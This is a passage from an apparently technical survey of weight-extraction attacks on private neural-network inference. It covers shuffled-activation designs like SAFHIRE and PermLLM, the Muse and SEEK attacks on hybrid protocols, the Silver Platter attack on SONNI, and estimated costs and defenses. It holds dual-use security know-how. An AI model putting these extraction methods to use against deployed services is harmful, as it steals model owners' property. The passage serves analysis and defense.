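It would also protect only against a client that follows the protocol. The client computes the non-linear functions itself, so a dishonest one could add a tiny amount to its results to create the differences it needs. These could be larger than the differences truncation provides, which would make the linear system easier to solve. Li and colleagues exclude such changes because allowing them would make the attack trivial.

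Adding noise could work in the opposite way, by making the runs too different to align. Reducing precision from 18 bits to 14 makes the truncation error 16 times as large and raises the number of mismatches in Pythia-70m's longer vector from 2 to 52. Increasing the error by another factor of 16, to about 0.001, might scramble a large part of the vector. Li and colleagues expect noise to give only partial protection because too much reduces the model's accuracy, but they do not measure this trade-off. Noise can also help the attacker by making the vectors more varied. In some of their tests, the recovered weights were more accurate at 14 bits than at higher precision.

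They also suggest computing layer normalization privately and leaving only softmax and GELU to the client. Securing layer normalization adds much less overhead than securing these functions because it needs only one reciprocal square root per vector. The client would then lack either the input or the output of each linear layer.

Li and colleagues say that this makes weight recovery impossible, but they offer no proof or experiment. Layer normalization is almost linear for small changes in activations. A client might therefore still learn the combined effect of the layers on either side of the normalization, but would have to separate their individual effects.

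The designers of PermLLM and Centaur do not appear to have published a reply.

### Sorted weights from a single layer

Researchers have also returned to shuffling for image networks. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAFHIRE, in which the server computes linear layers under encryption and the client applies the ReLU to shuffled activations. It was up to 7.6 times faster than Orion, which runs the whole network under homomorphic encryption. Kim and Lee attacked this design without aligning any vectors.

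Their client sends a layer an input of all zeros, then inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For the first layer of the toy network, the true outputs are (4, 2) for the input (0, 0), (6, −2) for (1, 0) and (3, 3) for (0, 1). The client receives the two values in each pair in an unknown order and sorts them. It therefore learns a sorted list of the biases and, for each column of weights, a sorted list of the weights plus the biases.

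A layer with d inputs needs d + 1 such requests. Kim and Lee recovered the sorted values without error from all 21 shuffled layers of a ResNet-20, using 5,712 requests to individual layers. They also confirmed that the method works on larger image classifiers, including the Transformer ViT-B/16.

Sorted columns are less useful than a working copy of the model because the client does not know which numbers belong to the same neuron. In the toy layer, the 6 could go with the bias 4 or the bias 2, which would make the weight 2 or 4. One more request, with the input (1, 1), returns 5 and −1. Only pairing the 6 with the bias 4 fits these outputs, since 6 + 3 − 4 = 5. Matching the values is much harder in a real layer, which has hundreds of outputs and many repeated values. Kim and Lee claim only that the sorted values can identify a model, reveal which model it derives from and improve other extraction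 attacks.

The SAFHIRE paper argues that encryption noise and shuffling together provide differential privacy, a formal limit on how much the output can reveal about a change in the input. Kim and Lee object that this guarantee compares two inputs to the same model, whereas protecting a model means preventing the client from telling two models apart. The client can also remove the noise by rounding, because correct decryption requires the noise to stay below half the spacing between permitted values. When Kim and Lee increased the noise enough to stop their attack, the networks were no longer useful.

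Biswas, Chartier and colleagues say that shuffling makes it "practically impossible for a client to reconstruct the model", and that a client can recover at most a reordered weight matrix for each layer. If the server shuffles both the inputs and the outputs, they say, the client can recover only the distribution of the matrix's values. But a client that has the reordered matrices and can match the orders between layers has a working copy of the network.

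## What the attacks cost and which designs remain exposed (2025–2026)

A client needs a few days to extract a ResNet-18 through a current hybrid protocol if the server returns logits, and centuries if it returns only labels. These estimates are the query counts of the Muse and SEEK attacks multiplied by the time and traffic of a single inference.

### The total for a ResNet-18

For a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters and 1,000 classes, the Muse formula gives 11,700 queries, though the true number is probably closer to 22,000. SEEK needs about 536 million queries.

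*Jaguar* (Jeong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides recent measurements for a single query. Like Cheetah, Jaguar writes numbers into polynomial coefficients, but it encrypts them modulo a power of two. The server can then compute a convolution by shifting coefficients and multiplying them by single weights, which is usually faster than multiplying whole polynomials. It can also drop the surplus fractional digits while the numbers are still encrypted, so the ReLU works on shorter numbers and the parties need no separate truncation step. A query transfers about 330 megabytes and takes 15.94 seconds over a 62.5-megabyte-per-second connection or 8.64 seconds over a faster local network.

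The table assumes that the client runs its queries one after another. The OptiPrime row uses the 2.9 seconds that Yu and colleagues report, and the other rows use Jeong and colleagues' measurements.

| Protocol | Time per query | Muse attack (logits) | SEEK attack (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, slower connection | 36.94 s | 5 to 9 days | 627 years |
| Jaguar, slower connection | 15.94 s | 2 to 4 days | 271 years |
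| Jaguar, local network | 8.64 s | 1 to 2 days | 147 years |
| OptiPrime | 2.9 s | 9 to 18 hours | 49 years |

Over Jaguar, the Muse attack would transfer 4 to 7 terabytes, and SEEK would transfer 177 petabytes. Running sessions in parallel would save time without reducing the traffic. To finish SEEK in a month, a client would need about 3,300 simultaneous sessions and 68 gigabytes per second of bandwidth.

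The Muse attack is therefore practical for one person with a fast internet connection. SEEK is impractical against a network of this size but feasible against smaller ones. Extracting a LeNet-5 with about 44,000 parameters would take 2 million queries. At 6.29 seconds per query, the figure for Gazelle in the BAYHENN comparison, this would take about 150 days on one connection or five days on 30 connections.

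The large number of ImageNet classes makes ResNet-18 an unusually easy target for the Muse attack, but its ImageNet weights are already free to download. A private network of the same design that grades a disease on a five-point scale would give the client only five equations per query, so the attack would take about 2.2 million queries, or 13 months on one connection.

A better label-only attack could need fewer queries than SEEK, which measures weights more precisely than a service has to store them. Yu and colleagues ran ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights and activations, and its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.76% to 69.51%. A label from 1,000 classes carries at most 10 bits, so recovering 11.7 million 8-bit weights would still take at least 9.4 million labels if the weights cannot be compressed. At Jaguar's speed over the slower connection, collecting them with consecutive queries would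 take almost five years.

A client that only wants a network of similar quality can train a substitute. By Chen and Fan's count, this takes less than one label per parameter. If one label for each of ImageNet's about 1.3 million training images were enough, the queries would take eight months on one connection.

### What a server can do without seeing the inputs

The server cannot check inputs or outputs, but it knows which account is connected and how many queries that account has made. It also chooses what the protocol returns. The table shows how some simple measures would affect the totals for ResNet-18, using illustrative limits and prices.

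| Measure | Muse attack (logits) | SEEK attack (labels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11,700 to 22,000 queries | 536 million queries |
| Lifetime limit of 1,000 queries per account | 12 to 22 accounts | 536,000 accounts |
| 1 cent per query | $117 to $220 | $5.4 million |
| $5 per query | $58,500 to $110,000 | $2.7 billion |
| Noise that forces ten repetitions | 117,000 to 220,000 queries | 5.4 billion queries |

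A query limit works only if the server can stop one person from opening many accounts. Because the Muse client can choose all its shifts in advance, it can query from many accounts at the same time and combine the results. A limit low enough to stop this attack would also block a hospital that screens a few thousand patients.

Charging for each query has a similar drawback. A hospital might pay $5 for a diagnosis, but an email provider could not pay $5 to check each message for spam.

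Returning only labels is a far stronger defense, multiplying the number of queries an attack needs by between 24,000 and 46,000. The server needs only one extra joint computation per query, for the argmax. However, honest clients lose the scores, which a doctor may need to judge how certain a diagnosis is. Returning the five highest logits would be a compromise. An attacker would get about five equations per query and need roughly 2.3 million queries, about as many as for the five-class network.

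The effect of output noise on extraction is harder to assess. In RobPI, Xue and colleagues add random noise near the end of the network. They report that this raises the number of queries an attacker needs more than tenfold and cuts the attack's success rate by about 92%. But they tested an attack that alters an image until the network misclassifies it, and did not test extraction.

Noise probably protects the weights less well. Suppose the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each logit, and the client wants to estimate a last-layer weight to within about 0.005. If the client sets the activation to 1, it has to average about 10,000 answers. Setting the activation to 100 makes the weight's effect on the logit a hundred times as large, so one answer is enough. Jaguar's published parameters allow values up to about 2,000 between layers, so an activation of 100 would fit. Signals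 from early layers may fade before they reach the logits, so noise could protect those layers' weights better.

Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a client can average away zero-mean noise and suggest using a non-zero mean instead. But a constant mean in the logits would act like an extra bias, which the Muse client would measure along with the real bias and subtract.

### Which designs keep intermediate values from the client

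None of these measures stops the client from shifting its shares. A different design can prevent this if the client never handles intermediate values or cannot change them unnoticed. Biswas and colleagues, who built SAFHIRE, compare several families of designs on this basis. They also note that extraction from final outputs remains possible in all of them, and that the designers of these systems leave it out of scope.

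The comparison includes Concrete-ML, a current open-source library from Zama. Its hybrid mode shows activations to the client, the same shortcut GELU-Net uses. Without further protection, a client could recover a ResNet-18 by least squares in about 513 queries.

| Design | What the client handles | Can the client shift it? | Remaining routes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations shown, as in Concrete-ML's hybrid mode | Activations | Yes | Least squares |
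| Shuffled activations, as in PermLLM and SAFHIRE | Activations in a secret order | Yes | Aligning or sorting them |
| Hybrid protocol with semi-honest security | Secret shares | Yes | Muse and SEEK attacks |
| Hybrid protocol with authenticated shares | Tagged secret shares | Only with detection | Black-box extraction |
| Garbled circuit for the whole network | Wire labels | No | Black-box extraction |
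| Fully homomorphic inference | Encrypted input and output | No | Black-box extraction |
| Several servers | Its own input and output | No, but a server can | Black-box extraction, or a cheating server |

Running the whole network in a garbled circuit leaves the client no shares to shift, provided that the oblivious transfers are also secure against a cheating client. The obstacle is traffic, because an 8-bit multiplication needs roughly 2 kilobytes of garbled gates and ResNet-18 performs about 1.8 billion multiplications per image. One query would therefore take almost 4 terabytes, about as much as the entire Muse attack over Jaguar. XONN, an earlier system, avoids most of this by restricting the network to one-bit weights, which garbled circuits can multiply with almost no traffic. But the owner has to train the network specially for one-bit weights, and they usually reduce accuracy.

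A model owner can also split the network into shares and give them to two or three servers that different companies run. The client sends each server a share of its input and combines the shares of the output, so it can't alter the values computed in between, but a cheating server can. Jagielski and colleagues showed how such a server can tamper with training by adding errors, and the same method applies to inference. They simulated the attacks in floating point and expect fixed-point arithmetic to give attackers more opportunities, because truncation is another step to tamper with. To extract the network, the server would also need the outputs, which its operator could get by signing up as a client. Protocols with malicious security, such as Mosformer, block this attack.

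### The price of removing the interaction

Fully homomorphic inference needs only one exchange of messages, and Biswas and colleagues classify it as secure against malicious clients. That security also requires the encryption to hide the function the server computes from a client that sends malformed ciphertexts, which ordinary function privacy does not guarantee.

Bootstrapping is the main overhead, taking 63% to 82% of the time in Biswas and colleagues' tests of Orion. Orion also replaces the ReLU with a polynomial or another smooth function that it can approximate, which requires more multiplications. *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* (2026) counts 128 bootstraps for one ResNet-18 inference and tests how much a programmable chip, or FPGA, speeds it up. *AscendFHE* (2026) reports times on Huawei's Ascend 910B3, an AI processor.

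| System | Network | Image size | Time per inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar (hybrid), slower connection | ResNet-18 | 224 × 224 | 15.94 s |
| Orion, one processor thread | ResNet-18 | 64 × 64 | 1,253.9 s |
| Orion, one processor thread | ResNet-34 | 224 × 224 | 10,819.6 s |
| Fully homomorphic, ordinary processor | ResNet-18 | 64 × 64 | 560.7 s |
| Fully homomorphic, with FPGA | ResNet-18 | 64 × 64 | 301.0 s |
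| AscendFHE | BERT-base | Text | 626 s |
| AscendFHE | Llama 3 8B | Text | 48,814 s |

Even with the FPGA, fully homomorphic inference takes 19 times as long as Jaguar, although it processes images with less than a tenth as many pixels. The ratio is rough because the hardware differs. Biswas and colleagues had to run the ResNet-34 test on a server with almost 3 terabytes of memory. Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, took more than 13 hours.

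The gap can be much smaller. *NeuJeans* (2023) reports times as low as 5.35 seconds for fully homomorphic inference with convolutional networks. Its largest speedup was for a version of ResNet-18 that replaces the ReLUs with simple polynomials, where NeuJeans accelerates a larger share of the work.

Removing the interaction also makes it harder to hide the logits. Xue and colleagues say that all current fully homomorphic methods return the output of the last linear layer. Finding the highest logit under encryption takes many comparisons, which require a lot of computation without the client's help. Black-box attackers therefore get the logits, which are more informative than the top label alone. But at 301 seconds per query, collecting 1.3 million answers to train a substitute would take 12 years if the queries ran one after another, and honest clients face the same delay on each query.

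### When the server helps the client

Fully homomorphic encryption can fail completely if the model's owner rents the server from another company. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes an attack on this arrangement. The client and the model's owner encrypt their data under separate keys, and the server computes on both. The result is encrypted under both keys. The owner removes its layer of encryption first, then the client removes the other and reads the answer.

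In Sperling and Kulkarni's Silver Platter attack, a dishonest server sends back the model's encrypted parameters instead of the inference result. The owner removes its layer of encryption as usual, and the client decrypts the parameters. The owner cannot notice the swap because the client's key still hides the contents, and it may not look at them because an honest result is the client's private data.

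Each reply can carry as many parameters as the ciphertext has slots. With 1,024 slots, extracting all of ResNet-18 would take about 11,400 queries, close to the lower estimate for the Muse attack. The client needs no shares or logits and does not have to solve equations.

SONNI, the proposed remedy, hides test calculations among the real ones:

1. The client encrypts its input and leaves some slots empty.
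2. The owner fills the empty slots with a secret random input and shuffles all the slots. It gives the server its encrypted model for the client's slots and a random function of the same form for the test slots.
3. The server computes on every slot without knowing which ones are tests.
4. The owner multiplies every result by a random number and removes its layer of encryption. The client can now read the disguised results.
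5. The client sends a hash, or short fingerprint, of the disguised test results. The owner calculates the expected hash itself.
6. If the hashes match, the owner reveals the random numbers and the client recovers its answer. Otherwise, the owner stops.

A server that fills the whole reply with parameters also overwrites the test slots and fails the check. Its best strategy is to replace one slot per reply, which goes undetected if that slot is not a test. Sperling and Kulkarni consider a model with 32,768 parameters, where only two of 1,024 slots (0.2%) are tests. The chance of stealing every parameter undetected is 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸.

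This figure assumes that the first failed check ends the attack. The server would steal an average of about 511 parameters (1.6% of the model) before failing with two test slots, and about 31 with 32 slots. A failed check also does not show who cheated. Sperling and Kulkarni acknowledge that a dishonest client could fail on purpose to get an honest server blacklisted. If the owner tolerates failures for this reason, the theft can continue.

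The 0.2% figure also excludes some of the work. The client has to learn which slots were tests to compute the hash, and it could tell the server. The owner therefore needs a new order for every query and has to encrypt and send the rearranged model each time. SONNI does not support functions that rotate the slots of a ciphertext, which Orion and similar systems use for convolutions. Sperling and Kulkarni analyze the probabilities but report no running times.

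### Current practice

New hybrid systems such as Jaguar (June 2026) and OptiPrime (September 2026) still assume an honest client, and both papers cite earlier protocols as precedent. Yu and colleagues write that the weights never leave the server and that OptiPrime adds no new messages or rounds. Neither property prevents the Muse or SEEK attack, because in both attacks the client changes only the shares that the protocol already lets it supply.

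OptiPrime's number range would not prevent the Muse attack either. The largest values in ResNet-18's convolutions need 18.5 bits, and switching off the ReLUs requires about one more, which fits within the 21-bit range Yu and colleagues use. Nobody has published a test of either attack on Jaguar or OptiPrime, but both systems give the client additive shares before and after each ReLU, which the attacks need.

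Most of these systems are research prototypes. Alibaba describes its public code for Cheetah as a proof of concept. OptiPrime runs on a commercial encryption accelerator, and two of its developers work at a security company, which suggests some commercial interest. But there is no public evidence that a hybrid protocol serves paying customers, or that anyone has used the Muse or SEEK attack outside a laboratory. The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence of safety, because there may be few services to attack and a server with semi-honest security could not detect the shifts.
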